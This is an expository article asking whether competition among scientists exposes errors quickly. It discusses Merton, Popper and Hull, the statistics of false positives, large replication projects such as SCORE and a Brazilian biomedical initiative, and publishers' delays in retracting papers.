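# Does competition between scientists catch mistakes quickly?

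## Why would competition between scientists expose mistakes?

Some published findings are wrong. Self-correction is the usual name for the process by which researchers discover such errors, announce them and stop building on them. A long tradition in the sociology and philosophy of science holds that rivalry drives this process, so it does not require scientists to be unusually honest or open-minded. Scientists gain standing through credit for results and lose it when someone shows their work to be wrong. This reputational competition gives each of them a reason to look for faults in what the others publish. A common defence of science goes further and claims that these faults come to light soon after publication.

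### Credit, scepticism and rivalry

The American sociologist Robert Merton argued in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942) that scientists who publish a discovery give it away, since anybody may then use it, and keep only recognition and esteem. This arrangement normally leads to disputes over priority, the credit that goes to whoever publishes a finding first, such as the dispute between Newton and Leibniz over the calculus. It also encourages scientists to publish, because an unpublished discovery earns no credit. In *Why Scientists Behave Scientifically* (1996), the philosopher David Hull traced this winner-takes-all rule to the seventeenth century and explained it as a device to force scientists to publish. He argued that they would otherwise hold a discovery back and exploit its obvious consequences first, but the rule makes this risky because a competitor may publish in the meantime.

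Merton thought scientists were bound by a norm of organised scepticism, which requires them to suspend judgement on a claim until they have examined it by the standards of evidence and logic. He saw no satisfactory evidence that people who become scientists have more integrity than others. He credited the "virtual absence of fraud" in the history of science to the scrutiny of fellow experts, who can verify results. Doctors and lawyers, by contrast, deal mostly with clients who cannot judge their work. Merton admitted that competition for priority might tempt some scientists to beat their rivals by illicit means, but he thought they had little opportunity to do so. He gave no figures for any of this, and he added that this scrutiny is a weaker check when scientists address the lay public instead of each other.

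The philosopher Karl Popper similarly attributed scientific objectivity to the "friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists" in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), in a passage that the blog idiolect reproduced in *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016). A theorist may be sure that a theory is unassailable, but competitors take that as a challenge, and they can settle the matter by public experience, which anybody who takes the trouble can repeat. Popper doubted that a scientist could do science alone. In *Popper's Sociology of Science and Its Political Deficit*, Jarvie (2023) retells his thought experiment about a well-trained Robinson Crusoe who goes on observing and theorising on his island but, with no critics to answer, soon produces something little better than soothsaying.

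In a 1961 lecture, printed in *The Positivist Dispute in German Sociology* (Adorno, Albert and colleagues, 1976), Popper said that natural scientists are just as partisan as other people and often very biased in favour of their pet ideas. He added that several outstanding physicists had founded schools that strongly resisted new ideas. He thought objectivity belonged to the group and arose from scientists criticising one another.

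Hull developed the idea into a mechanism in his book *Science as a Process* (1988), an evolutionary account of science that covers its social side as well as its concepts, as Koertge (1991) noted in *The Function of Credit in Hull's Evolutionary Model of Science*. In *Are Scientists Agents in Scientific Change?*, Heyes (1988) summed up the mechanism as "credit" and "checking". Hull (1988) summarized the book in *A Mechanism and Its Metaphysics*, starting from the observation that scientists want colleagues to accept their views and credit them for those views. In his account, the best thing one scientist can do for another is to build on their work with an explicit acknowledgement, and the worst is to ignore it. Scientists' need to use each other's work and their ability to test it keep this ambition within bounds.

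Hull argued that scientists punish "lying" (publishing faulty work, on purpose or not) much more severely than "stealing" (taking credit that belongs to someone else). Stealing harms only its victim, because a result is just as useful under the wrong name, whereas faulty work harms everyone who relies on it. Hull thought the harsher punishment explained why faulty work is much rarer. His example was Cyril Burt, the British psychologist known for studies of inherited intelligence. Colleagues were not much troubled while they thought Burt had only taken credit for his assistants' work. They became anxious when it began to appear that he had invented both the assistants and the research, because that cast doubt on everything they had published that relied on it.

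As evidence that the policing works, Hull cited a US National Institutes of Health official who reported in 1985 that only fifty cases of serious fraud had been detected among 20,000 projects over five years. That rate, a quarter of one per cent, excludes undetected fraud. Hull acknowledged the problem, noting that scientists are either much more honest than other professionals or extremely good at covering up.

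### The argument, premise by premise

Together, these accounts form an argument with four premises: rivals want to check one another's work, they are able to, their criticism gets published, and other scientists act on it. Each premise can be true for some errors and false for others.

Ambition is one of two reasons rivals have to check each other's work. Hull wrote in 1996 that scientists are bad at finding errors in their own favourite hypotheses, but that others are more than happy to find them and get credit for it, especially in "hot" areas. He also observed that scientists get very little credit for just repeating an experiment. Nobody knows beforehand whether a paper contains a mistake, so a critic risks months of work for credit that comes only if the paper turns out to be wrong.

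The other reason is that mistakes harm other scientists' work. Scientists almost always use each other's results without testing them, because research would otherwise be very slow. Theories connect these results, so an error in one is likely to produce errors in others. When scientists' own work starts to go wrong, they search for the cause, and the citations that gave credit help them assign blame. This exposes mistakes only in findings that others build on, since a false finding that nobody uses causes no trouble and gives nobody a reason to trace it.

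Rivals can check a result only if the research is open to them and they have the means to check it. Merton treated secrecy as a breach of the norms of science, and Popper's criterion was that everyone with the right training can repeat the experiment. But much research now needs expensive equipment, rare samples or confidential records, so only a handful of laboratories may be able to repeat it, some of them run by friends or former students of the people whose work needs checking.

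Publishing criticism depends on institutions. Popper's lecture listed competing journals and publishers, congresses, and a state that tolerates free discussion. Jarvie emphasised Popper's highest rule of scientific procedure, that no other rule may protect a statement against falsification. He then objected that Popper had modelled science on the Socratic seminar, in which all comers are equal and only argument counts. Actual science has schools of thought, seniority, journals that choose what to publish, and funders with preferences, and Popper did not explain how these affect who gets a hearing. Jarvie reads Popper as describing how scientific institutions ought to work, which removes part of the disagreement, but the claim that science corrects itself is about how they actually work.

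The remaining premise is that readers respond to mistakes. Hull thought they respond sharply because they have their own research to protect. Some scientists become known for work that is too hasty and careless, others for dull but reliable results, and colleagues trust them accordingly. Hull argued that duty and self-interest mostly favor the same behavior in science, unlike in professions that rely on appeals to duty. For example, he reported that physicians who own CAT scanners order twice as many scans for their patients.

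All four premises have critics, and formal models suggest that the race for credit can itself make published results less reliable. In *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* (2012), the medical researcher John Ioannidis denied that correction happens by default and warned that false findings go unchallenged without replication.

Merton, Popper and Hull did not estimate how many years competition takes to expose a mistake, so one can accept their arguments about rivalry and still think that a typical mistake survives for decades. Merton wrote that universal criteria settle competing claims "sooner or later". Popper expected the influence of a researcher's social or ideological background to disappear "in the long run", but granted that it always plays a part in the short run. Hull came closest to a claim about speed when he argued that scientific ideas should change fastest where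 research groups compete.

### Four kinds of mistake

How long a mistake is likely to last depends on its type. An honest slip might be a miscopied column, confused units or a bug in a program. A chance false positive is a finding that looks real because of luck in the sample, though the researchers did nothing wrong. Fabrication is the deliberate invention of data. A wrong theory may rest on sound observations but explain them incorrectly.

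Fabricators differ from scientists who make other kinds of errors because they intend to deceive, and institutions recognize this difference. The US National Academies distinguish honest errors, negligent errors, and errors that involve deception, including making up results (fabrication) and changing or misreporting them (falsification). The border is less clear in the laboratory, where researchers constantly decide which observations to discard. Hull pointed out that a culture killed by spilt coffee is an easy case, while many others are not. Gregor Mendel's pea counts fit his theory better than they should, and Hull doubted that anyone will ever know whether Mendel adjusted them consciously or unconsciously sorted borderline peas in his theory's favor. The difference hardly matters to those who rely on the result, but it matters a great deal for correction, because a person accused of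 fabrication has every reason to fight the charge.

The four kinds also call for different checks, whose names people often use interchangeably. Reproducibility means getting the published numbers again from the same data and the same analysis. Robustness means that a result survives other reasonable analyses of the same data. Replication means testing the claim again with new data. Recalculation exposes many slips within an afternoon, but it can't detect a chance false positive, which is in the data themselves and reproduces perfectly, as does competently invented data. Replication is the remedy for a chance finding. A failed replication may also expose fabrication, although the failure alone can't distinguish fabrication from a chance result in the original study.

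A wrong theory can survive all of these checks, since the observations behind it hold up however often people repeat them. Scientists then need a rival theory and an observation that the two predict differently, and even that may not persuade everyone. Jarvie recalls that the originators of steady-state cosmology tried for quite a few years to defend it against the Big Bang theory. Max Planck and Thomas Kuhn thought such resistance was typical of major changes in science.

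### Significance, power and null results

Chance false positives arise from the method many sciences use to decide whether they have found something. Suppose researchers give a new drug to 100 patients and a dummy pill to another 100, and more people recover in the group on the drug. Some difference between the groups would appear even if the drug were useless, since no two groups of people are alike. A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if the drug did nothing. This probability is called the p-value. By convention, many fields call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%.

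About one in twenty tests of useless drugs will therefore come out significant. The chance that a significant result is true also depends on the share of tested ideas that were true to begin with and on statistical power, which is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Power rises with the number of participants and is higher for large effects than for small ones. So it is a mistake, and a very common one, to assume that a significant result has a 95% chance of being true.

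An invented example shows how much these quantities matter, even when nobody makes a slip or lies. Suppose scientists test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true. With a power of 80%, they detect 80 of the true ones. Of the 900 false ideas, 5%, or 45, also come out significant, so 45 of the 125 apparent discoveries, or 36%, are false. If the studies are small and the power is only 20%, they detect 20 true ideas but still get 45 false ones, so 69% of the apparent discoveries are false.

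A null result is a study that finds no statistically significant effect. There may be no effect, or the study may have been too small to detect one. Journals and authors have often preferred positive results, and the tendency to publish these more often than null results is called publication bias. In the example above, the 45 false discoveries would then appear in journals, while many of the studies that contradict them would remain unpublished and unavailable to critics.

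One failed replication does not prove the original wrong, because a replication with 80% statistical power will miss a real effect of the expected size one time in five. In *Does Science Self-Correct?*, Clancy contrasts failed replications with retractions, which are formal notices that a published paper should no longer be relied on. Retractions are relatively unambiguous, but researchers still argue about what counts as a failure to replicate and even about whether the notion makes sense.

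### The correction chain

Fully correcting a scientific error takes four steps, which make up the correction chain: someone checks, the flaw becomes public, a journal marks the record, and people stop relying on the claim. The correction delay is the time from the error's publication to a given step, so a single error has several delays, and one may be short while another is very long.

Different people control each step. Checking can begin on the day of publication if the flaw is visible on the page, such as an impossible percentage, but a doubtful experiment has to wait until somebody has the money to repeat it and wants to. Going public takes a critic willing to sign a complaint, or at least post it somewhere, and often a journal that accepts it. Before the record is marked, an adjudicator, such as an editor or a university, has to decide whether the reported error is real. The outcome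 may be a correction, a retraction, or an expression of concern, which is a journal's formal warning that a paper is in doubt. Adjudicators may want to hear from the authors first, and if they suspect fabrication, an investigation may come before any notice. Finally, thousands of readers have to stop relying on the paper, but many of them read it years ago and have no particular reason to look at it again.

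Errors can also leave the chain halfway or skip a step. A scientist who traces a failed project back to someone else's faulty result, as Hull described, may just stop using the result and tell two or three friends, so other laboratories may not learn of the mistake. A whole field may also abandon a claim without any journal marking it as wrong.

Since most errors have to get through several steps, modest losses add up. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there are 1,000 published errors and that each step succeeds, within five years of publication, for 60% of the errors that reach it. Someone checks 600 of them, the flaw becomes public in 360 cases, journals mark 216 papers, and readers stop relying on about 130, or 13% of the original errors. Making one step perfect and leaving the others at 60% would raise the total only to about 22%. For half of the errors to get through all four steps,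 each step would have to succeed about 84% of the time.

Researchers can measure the average time to correction only for errors that somebody has found. In the illustration, the 130 errors that completed the chain all did so within five years. Anyone who studied only those errors would miss the other 870 and conclude that science corrects itself promptly.

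## How many published findings fail when someone finally checks them?

Researchers can avoid counting only the errors that somebody has already found by picking papers without knowing whether they are wrong and checking them all. Several teams have tried this since the early 2010s. The largest effort is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which began in 2019 with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency, and published its main results in *Nature* in April 2026. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part. The Center, a US non-profit, coordinated the sampling and many of the checks. The researchers sampled 3,900 papers published from 2009 to 2018 in 62 social and behavioural science journals, and tested subsets of them for replication, reproducibility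 and robustness.

### Testing the claims on new data

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. Every claim was a positive result, usually with a p-value below 5%. The organisers drew 1,500 eligible papers at random and then looked for teams with the skills and resources to repeat them, so feasibility determined which papers were tested. Each team wrote a protocol, using the original materials where it could get them. Independent reviewers and, if willing, at least one of the original authors critiqued the protocol, and the team registered it publicly before starting. Some teams recruited new participants, while others used existing data that the original authors had not used, such as a different survey. The samples gave a median power of 99.6% to detect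 an effect of the size originally reported.

The teams found a significant result in the original direction for 151 of the 274 claims, or 55.1%. Some papers supplied several claims, and when each paper counts once, 49.3% showed a significant effect in the original direction, 40.4% showed no significant effect, and 9.7% showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Tyner and colleagues converted the effects where possible to correlations, which run from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with the other, so these medians correspond to about 6% and 1% of the variation.

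Rates by discipline ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but the education figure is based on 13 papers, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

The replication rate also depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen measures and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. The highest rate comes from pooling the original estimate with the new one and testing whether the combined effect is significant. This counts the original result as evidence for itself, which is lenient if journals mostly publish positive results. The lowest comes from checking whether the original effect lies inside the replication's 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effect sizes that fit the new data. A real effect will often fail this test if it is half as large as originally reported, or if it is larger.

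Villaseñor and Nax (2026), in *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates*, found the same sensitivity when they compared 31 replication projects. Replication rates showed no overall improvement over time and no robust link to field or journal impact. They also suspect that some replicators favour extreme figures when choosing what to report, which would be publication bias in the replication literature.

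### Going back to the original data

Recalculating a published number should take less work than collecting new data, but a rival needs the original data to do it. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 of the sampled papers, both online and by contacting the authors, and obtained them for 144, or 24%. For another 38, they could rebuild the data set from its sources, such as public records. They then assessed 143 papers and reproduced the published numbers exactly in 53.6% of them and at least approximately in 73.5%, meaning within 15% of the original figures and, for p-values, within 0.05.

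Papers reproduced far more often when their authors had shared data and computer code. Where both were available, 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately and 77% precisely. Where the analysts had to rebuild the data set, the rates fell to 38% and 11%. The original authors did not necessarily make mistakes in those cases, since the analysts may have guessed wrongly about a step that the paper never described. But the low rates show how little a reader can verify from the paper alone. Miske and colleagues found data for more than half of the political science papers, 39% of those in economics and about 3% of those in education.

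In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026) took one claim from each of 100 papers and gave the data to at least five independent analysts, who tested the claim in whatever way they thought best. Of the 396 reanalyses that gave an effect size that could be compared with the original, 34% came within 0.05 of it in Cohen's d, which measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations, and 57% came within 0.2.

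The analysts' conclusions varied less than their numerical results. In 74% of all 504 reanalyses the analyst agreed with the original paper, in 24% the analyst found no effect or could not tell, and in 2% the analyst found an effect in the opposite direction. The analysts unanimously upheld only 34 of the 100 claims, but a majority upheld 80. Claims from experiments held up better than those from observational data, which leave analysts more choices. The analysts' self-rated expertise made no visible difference. The sample probably makes the literature look more reliable than it is, because Aczel and colleagues left out papers whose data they could not get or whose published results they could not reproduce. The analysts had also seen the original paper, which may have led some of them to use similar methods, although others may have enjoyed finding something different.

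A paper that passes one of these tests may well fail another. SCORE researchers combined the evidence and found that the various measures of credibility were only weakly related, so a rival who reruns the code and gets the published numbers has learned little about whether the finding will hold in a new sample.

### Other fields and earlier projects

The SCORE rates were not a shock, given the results of earlier, smaller projects. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported on replications of 100 psychology studies. It got a significant result in the original direction for 36% of them, and the replicators judged 39% successful, the figure that The New York Times (2026) quotes. In 2016 Colin Camerer and colleagues replicated 11 of 18 laboratory experiments in economics (61%). Two years later another team led by Camerer replicated 13 of 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*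 (62%). These projects mostly tested experiments that a team could rerun in a laboratory or online, while SCORE also covered analyses of surveys and official statistics.

Biomedicine does no better. Cancer biologists who worked with Brian Nosek, the head of the Center for Open Science, repeated 50 experiments on animals and human cells, and fewer than half of the results held up. In July 2026 the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative reported a broader test in *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*. It sampled papers from 1998 to 2017 by Brazilian authors that used one of three common laboratory methods: a dye test of how many cells in a dish are alive and active, a measurement of gene activity, or a test that scores anxiety in rodents by how they explore a raised maze. The initiative planned for three laboratories to repeat each of 60 experiments without seeing the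 original results.

Fifty-six laboratories carried out 143 replications, and a committee that had not seen the outcomes accepted 90 of them, covering 45 experiments. Between 20% and 44% of the experiments replicated, depending on which of five criteria one uses. The typical difference between treated and untreated groups was 80% in the original papers and 8% in the replications. Some replications had less statistical power than planned because their measurements were noisier than the published ones, but the replication rate was still only 26% to 38% among the 35 experiments with adequate power.

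The organisers had excluded experiments that would cost more than about 1,300 dollars to repeat or that needed materials one could not buy, so many ordinary laboratories, including the original authors' competitors, could have checked these results. In eLife's *Reproducibility*, an interview with the coordinating team, the team put the whole budget at about 208,000 dollars, or roughly 2,300 dollars for each valid replication.

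In the Center for Open Science's *Replicability Project*, which is still under way, researchers are retesting claims about health behaviour from papers published between 2015 and 2024. The Center plans to release all the outcomes starting in December 2026. It has already used the results for 41 claims, of which 46% replicated.

### Why honest research can fail half the time

The earlier example of 1,000 tested ideas showed that many significant results can be false even when nobody cheats or slips up. More generally, let π be the share of tested hypotheses that are true. With a 5% threshold, the share of significant results that are true is

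(π × power) / (π × power + (1 − π) × 0.05).

If one in five tested hypotheses is true, about 71% of significant results are true when studies have 50% power, and half are true when studies have 20% power.

If someone replicated all these significant results in samples large enough to detect almost every true effect, a false finding would still come out significant in the original direction about 2.5% of the time. Replicators would therefore confirm about 72% of the results from the studies with 50% power and about 51% of those from the studies with 20% power. The SCORE figure of 49% is close to the latter, but it doesn't follow that social scientists typically work with 20% power, because a field with 50% power in which only one hypothesis in twelve is true would produce almost the same rate. We can't tell from a replication rate alone whether scientists run studies that are too small or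 test ideas that are too unlikely to be true.

### What does a failed replication show?

The calculation above assumes that every failed replication exposes a false finding, which defenders of original results reject. One of their arguments is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. In a study of 100 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.20 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, every study of that size that reports a significant effect in the right direction overstates it by a factor of about two or more, so an honest replication will seem disappointing even though the effect is real.

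SCORE contributed to this shrinkage by choosing only positive results. To measure how much this mattered, Tyner and colleagues extracted every claim from 200 papers, whether significant or not. Of the 3,066 claims, 89.6% were significant, so SCORE's selection removed only about a tenth of them. Most of the filtering had happened earlier, when authors and journals decided what to print. Regression to the mean therefore explains the shrinkage well, but it does little to excuse the papers, because their readers had no way of knowing that the printed effects were too large.

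A failed replication is weaker evidence against an individual claim if the true effect is smaller than the published one. The power of 99.6% refers to effects as large as those published. The median replication had 545 participants, and a study of that size would detect a true correlation of 0.10 only about 65% of the time. If a finding starts with an even chance of being true, a failed replication lowers that chance to less than 1% when the true effect would be as large as published, but only to about 26% when it would be 0.10.

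López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reached a similar conclusion by simulating studies like those in SCORE. One original study and one replication of typical size often provide too little information to tell whether a finding replicated, by any of the thirteen measures. López-Nicolás then combined each pair using methods that correct for bias in the original. The combined estimates were much closer to the replication than to the original, but they still ruled out a zero effect in 59.2% to 81.3% of pairs, depending on the method. On this reading, many of the "failed" findings are real effects that are too small to matter much.

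Defenders also say that the world has changed since the original study. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American experiment that showed people material about President Obama. A replicator today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and each choice depends on a guess about what made the original work. Some evidence supports this objection. In 9.7% of papers, the new effect was significant in the opposite direction from the original. Chance alone would produce about 2.5% even if every original finding were false, so some of these pairs of studies probably differed in a way that affected the result.

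Two results count against the explanation that findings fail because the people, place or time have changed. Replication success did not vary significantly with the year of publication, although older findings have had more time to become outdated, and replications with newly recruited participants succeeded about as often as those with existing data. A claim that holds only for the people, place and year of the original study is also much narrower than what most papers say in their titles.

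The remaining objection is that the replicators did the experiments badly, a serious worry in laboratory biology, where technique matters a lot. The Brazilian laboratories departed from their own protocols in 95% of replications, and the committee rejected 53 of the 143. The coordinating team told eLife that most academic laboratories are not used to working to fixed rules. But including the rejected replications barely changed the rates. The Initiative also found that the replications differed a good deal from one another, as one would expect if the methods are hard, but differed even more from the original paper. Poor technique would explain why the replications differed from one another, but not why they differed more from the original.

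The original authors' objections are therefore strongest for a single paper, where chance, context or technique could each explain a failure. They are much weaker for the overall rate, because replications by new teams, with reviewed protocols and large samples, give similar results in field after field. Tyner and colleagues point out that a successful replication does not prove a claim either, since both studies can use the same faulty questionnaire or confuse cause and effect in the same way.

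### Can anyone tell in advance?

DARPA created its SCORE programme to find a quick way to judge research without repeating it. Adam Russell, the programme manager who conceived it, told The New York Times he wanted something like a credit score for science. Two teams collected human forecasts for 3,000 papers. One ran prediction markets, in which participants traded assets tied to replication outcomes, and used the price as the probability that a finding would replicate. The other had small groups discuss a claim by a set procedure and then combined their estimates mathematically.

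Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, compared the forecasts with 37 replications. The markets were right 73% of the time and the discussion groups 68%, compared with 50% for random guessing. These figures are rough because there were so few replications. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and replication results for a set of classic articles. They judged that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting it.

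AI systems did worse at first. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) built three, including a market of trading bots, and none could tell claims that replicate from claims that do not.

Later systems did better. In 2025 the Center for Open Science opened a public contest to forecast replication results. It scored teams by the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), so lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. None of the 10 teams in the opening round beat that figure on 132 claims, but all 15 in the next round did, on 130 claims. In the last round 15 teams, six of them new to the contest, forecast 46 claims from the health behaviour project, and 8 beat 0.25 on the 41 claims whose replications were complete. The rankings in that round were still informative,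 as 61% of the claims that the models rated highest replicated, against 29% of those they rated lowest. The models were overconfident about the claims they rated highest, perhaps because the claims in earlier rounds had replicated more often.

In the human forecasts, people who had not repeated the study, and mostly had no stake in it, could often pick out the weak claims. Presumably many specialists in the same field could have done so when the paper came out. In the Brazilian project, too, researchers' predictions correlated with the results (0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement). So some of the knowledge that rivals need to catch mistakes already exists, but a suspicion doesn't help correct a mistake until someone pays to test it and publishes the result.

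### How late the verdicts came

The papers in these projects had stood for years before their tests arrived:

| Project | Original papers | Results public | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 2008 | 2015 | 7 |
| Laboratory economics | 2011–2014 | 2016 | 2–5 |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 2010–2015 | 2018 | 3–8 |
| SCORE | 2009–2018 | 2026 | 8–17 |
| Brazilian biomedicine | 1998–2017 | 2025 (first version) | 8–27 |
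| Health behaviour | 2015–2024 | 2026 | 2–11 |

The organisers chose which years to sample, so the last column shows how long the claims had been in circulation, not how long a check takes. Other scientists may have criticised some of the papers earlier, or a competitor may have refuted them in print, but SCORE did not set out to measure that. It does show that a large share of findings in well-known journals would have failed a good test at any time in those 8 to 17 years, and that their status was still uncertain enough for the test to be worth running.

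These verdicts came from hundreds of volunteers who joined SCORE through an open call, rather than from rivals. A defence agency paid for the project and a non-profit organised it. Under rules the organisers had set beforehand, volunteers earned co-authorship of a replication paper with 292 authors, whether or not the original finding held up. They therefore lacked a rival's incentive to find a failure. This also means that the best evidence on how often published claims are wrong comes from people who were not motivated by the usual competition for credit.

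A check can come sooner if someone arranges it. The Institute for Replication, a network founded by the economist Abel Brodeur, worked with the journal *Psychological Science* on 64 articles from 2024 and 2025. In *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) report that 58.2% of the articles were fully reproducible from the final data set, but only 28.4% from the raw data. Much of the trouble arose in data cleaning and exclusions, before the analysis. These results appeared one to two years after the papers, but they tested only whether the published results could be recalculated, and the journal had agreed to the checks.

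Replication is rare in ordinary publishing, although nobody keeps a full count. The closest is the public database behind FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?*, which lists just over 4,700 original findings, across disciplines, with a recorded attempt at replication or reproduction. Scientists publish more than 10 million works a year, according to The New York Times. Many of those contain no claim that could be retested, and the database is incomplete. But even if it has missed nine out of ten attempts, the corrected total would be under half a per cent of one year's publications.

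Money alone does not make replication common either. SCORE had funding, staff and a list of 1,500 eligible papers, but its teams started work on 198 and finished 164. Some studies were too costly, and no team with the right skills came forward for others. Replication is harder outside such programmes. When Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, could not replicate an AI paper's results, a journal rejected the report for lack of novelty.

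Rivals sometimes attack a claim at once. When the geochemist Clair Patterson calculated in 1953 that the Earth was 4.5 billion years old, some of the ablest critics in the field tried to disprove the figure and failed, by Patterson's account. The date mattered to many scientists, and they had the means to test it. But almost 50 years passed before an independent team repeated the dating of the hunting camp at Monte Verde in Chile. Archaeologists discovered the camp in 1976 and dated it to about 14,500 years ago, much earlier than any evidence of people in the Americas known at the time. In March 2026, the independent team put the human presence at between 4,200 and 8,200 years ago. The original researchers dispute the new dates.

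## How long does it take to retract or correct a faulty paper?

Once a flaw is found, someone still has to persuade an adjudicator that it is real, and the journal has to correct or retract the paper. These steps need no new experiment and little money, so one might expect them to go quickly.

### From complaint to notice

A retraction usually begins when someone writes to the journal's editor. That person may be one of the paper's authors, a rival, or a sleuth, someone who searches published papers for errors or signs of misconduct, often unpaid and from outside the field. The editor judges whether the complaint has substance and asks the authors to explain, often requesting the original data. If the reply doesn't settle the matter, and especially if the editor suspects fabrication, the editor refers the case to the authors' university, which, unlike the journal, can examine notebooks and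 question staff. The editor then decides whether to leave the paper alone, correct it or retract it. A retracted paper normally stays online with a notice explaining why it was retracted.

Most large publishers belong to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidelines recommend retraction when there is "clear evidence that the findings are unreliable". Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, treats the guidelines as the de facto standard but found that publishers apply them very differently. SAGE often issues an expression of concern first. Such notices make up 27% of its entries in the main database of retractions, compared with 8% at Elsevier. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high".

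Every step can stall, including the editor's. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist and probably the best-known sleuth, described this in a July 2019 interview with Science Chronicle, *Manipulation within a photo should always result in a retraction*. She said most journals sent her a standard acknowledgement and then nothing, even after several years. Some declined to act because the paper was more than six years old.

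Waiting for an author's reply takes time too, but the reply can save a sound paper. René Aquarius and Kim Wever, of the Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, once reported duplicated parts in a figure, and the author answered that the publisher had altered it. Editors used to replace labels by covering them with pieces of the same picture. The two researchers changed their minds, according to *Widespread image reuse, manipulation uncovered in animal studies of brain injury*, published by Retraction Watch, a news site that also built the main public database of retractions.

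Bik pointed out that universities have a conflict of interest, particularly when the accused researcher brings in a lot of grant money. An appeal can also delay a retraction for years after the verdict. In 2023, ACM announced that it would retract two papers by a pioneer of deepfakes for misconduct. In May 2026 it had retracted neither, because an appeal was waiting for a committee, ACM's director of publications said in Retraction Watch's *Elsevier retracts the least and reinstates the most, new analysis finds* (2026). He added that ACM is investigating well over 100 allegations at any given time.

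Even a quick and well-informed complaint may achieve little. Lisa Lobry de Bruyn, an agricultural researcher in Australia, co-wrote a 2023 paper on forest management in Bangladesh. In October 2025 another journal published an article on soil conservation in China whose methods and figures she found remarkably similar. She knew the older paper well and had her own credit to protect, so she complained within about two months, writing to the editors of both journals on 2 December, Retraction Watch reported. In November 2026 Elsevier was still investigating, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026).

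### How long retracted papers last

*Slaying the Undead* (Joëts and Mignon, 2025) measures the time from publication to retraction for 25,480 research articles that journals had retracted by 2023. The median was 640 days, or about 21 months. A quarter of the articles were retracted in less than 285 days, and another quarter took more than 1,387 days, or almost four years. The mean was 1,045 days because a few retractions took decades, the slowest 81 years.

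Joëts and Mignon then estimated how features of a paper affect the delay before retraction. Other things being equal, papers with data problems took 51% longer to retract than papers withdrawn for unspecified reasons. Plagiarism added 12.5% to the delay, faulty references shortened it by 17%, and an investigation by the journal lengthened it by 16%. The "data problems" category covers 11,556 of the articles, so the 51% is not a figure for fabrication alone. Still, one would expect a longer delay if people accused of inventing data fight the charge and somebody has to go through the raw records.

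They also found that the delay shrinks by about 7% for each later year of publication, which they attribute to closer scrutiny. Some, and perhaps most, of that trend comes from the sample's cutoff date. A paper from 2020 can appear in data that stop in 2023 only if its journal retracted it within about three years, whereas a paper from 1990 had 33 years. Retractions of recent papers would therefore look faster even if editors had not sped up.

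Delays also depend on the publisher. In *Correction of the scientific production*, a study of 4,844 retractions in the biomedical index PubMed, publishers' median delays ran from 9 to 43 months for mistakes and from 9 to 73 months for problems with images. Oppenlaender compared ten publishers across all fields, using 46,087 retractions up to early 2026:

| Publisher | Median days from publication to retraction | Retractions per 10,000 papers |
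|---|---|---|
| IEEE | 41 | 17.7 |
| ACM | 189 | 5.7 |
| Hindawi | 480 | 320.0 |
| Elsevier | 558 | 4.0 |
| Springer Nature | 643 | 9.1 |
| IOS Press | 651 | 283.8 |
| Taylor & Francis | 758 | 6.5 |
| SAGE | 818 | 5.5 |
| Wiley | 940 | 6.2 |
| PLOS | 1,568 | 26.8 |

### Why some publishers look fast

The longest median in the table is nearly forty times the shortest. Oppenlaender told Retraction Watch that the figure for IEEE, the engineers' professional body, "shows that it is feasible to issue fast retractions on a large-scale". He links that figure to a proactive policy that IEEE announced in 2019.

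The dates don't fit that explanation well. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts nearly 50 papers at once* (2019) reports that the database already held just under 7,500 IEEE retractions in December 2019, and Oppenlaender counted 10,094 in 2026. About three quarters of them therefore came before the policy could have had any effect. Teschler, executive editor of the engineering magazine *Design World*, found that more than 7,300 of the retractions were of short conference papers, the vast majority from 2009 to 2011. IEEE told him that it had found conference papers that did not meet its guidelines. When Retraction Watch first noticed the withdrawals, a search for "retraction" in the abstracts of one 2011 e-business conference returned 1,281 results.

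IEEE was quick because it retracted papers in bulk. About 98% of its retractions are of conference papers, and 9,526 of the notices give little or no reason. A publisher that retracts a whole conference's papers doesn't have to decide whether any particular result is true, a question that editors, authors and universities can spend years discussing. ACM's median is short for a similar reason, since 347 of its 354 retractions came in one quarter of 2021, when it withdrew the proceedings of two conferences over corrupted peer review.

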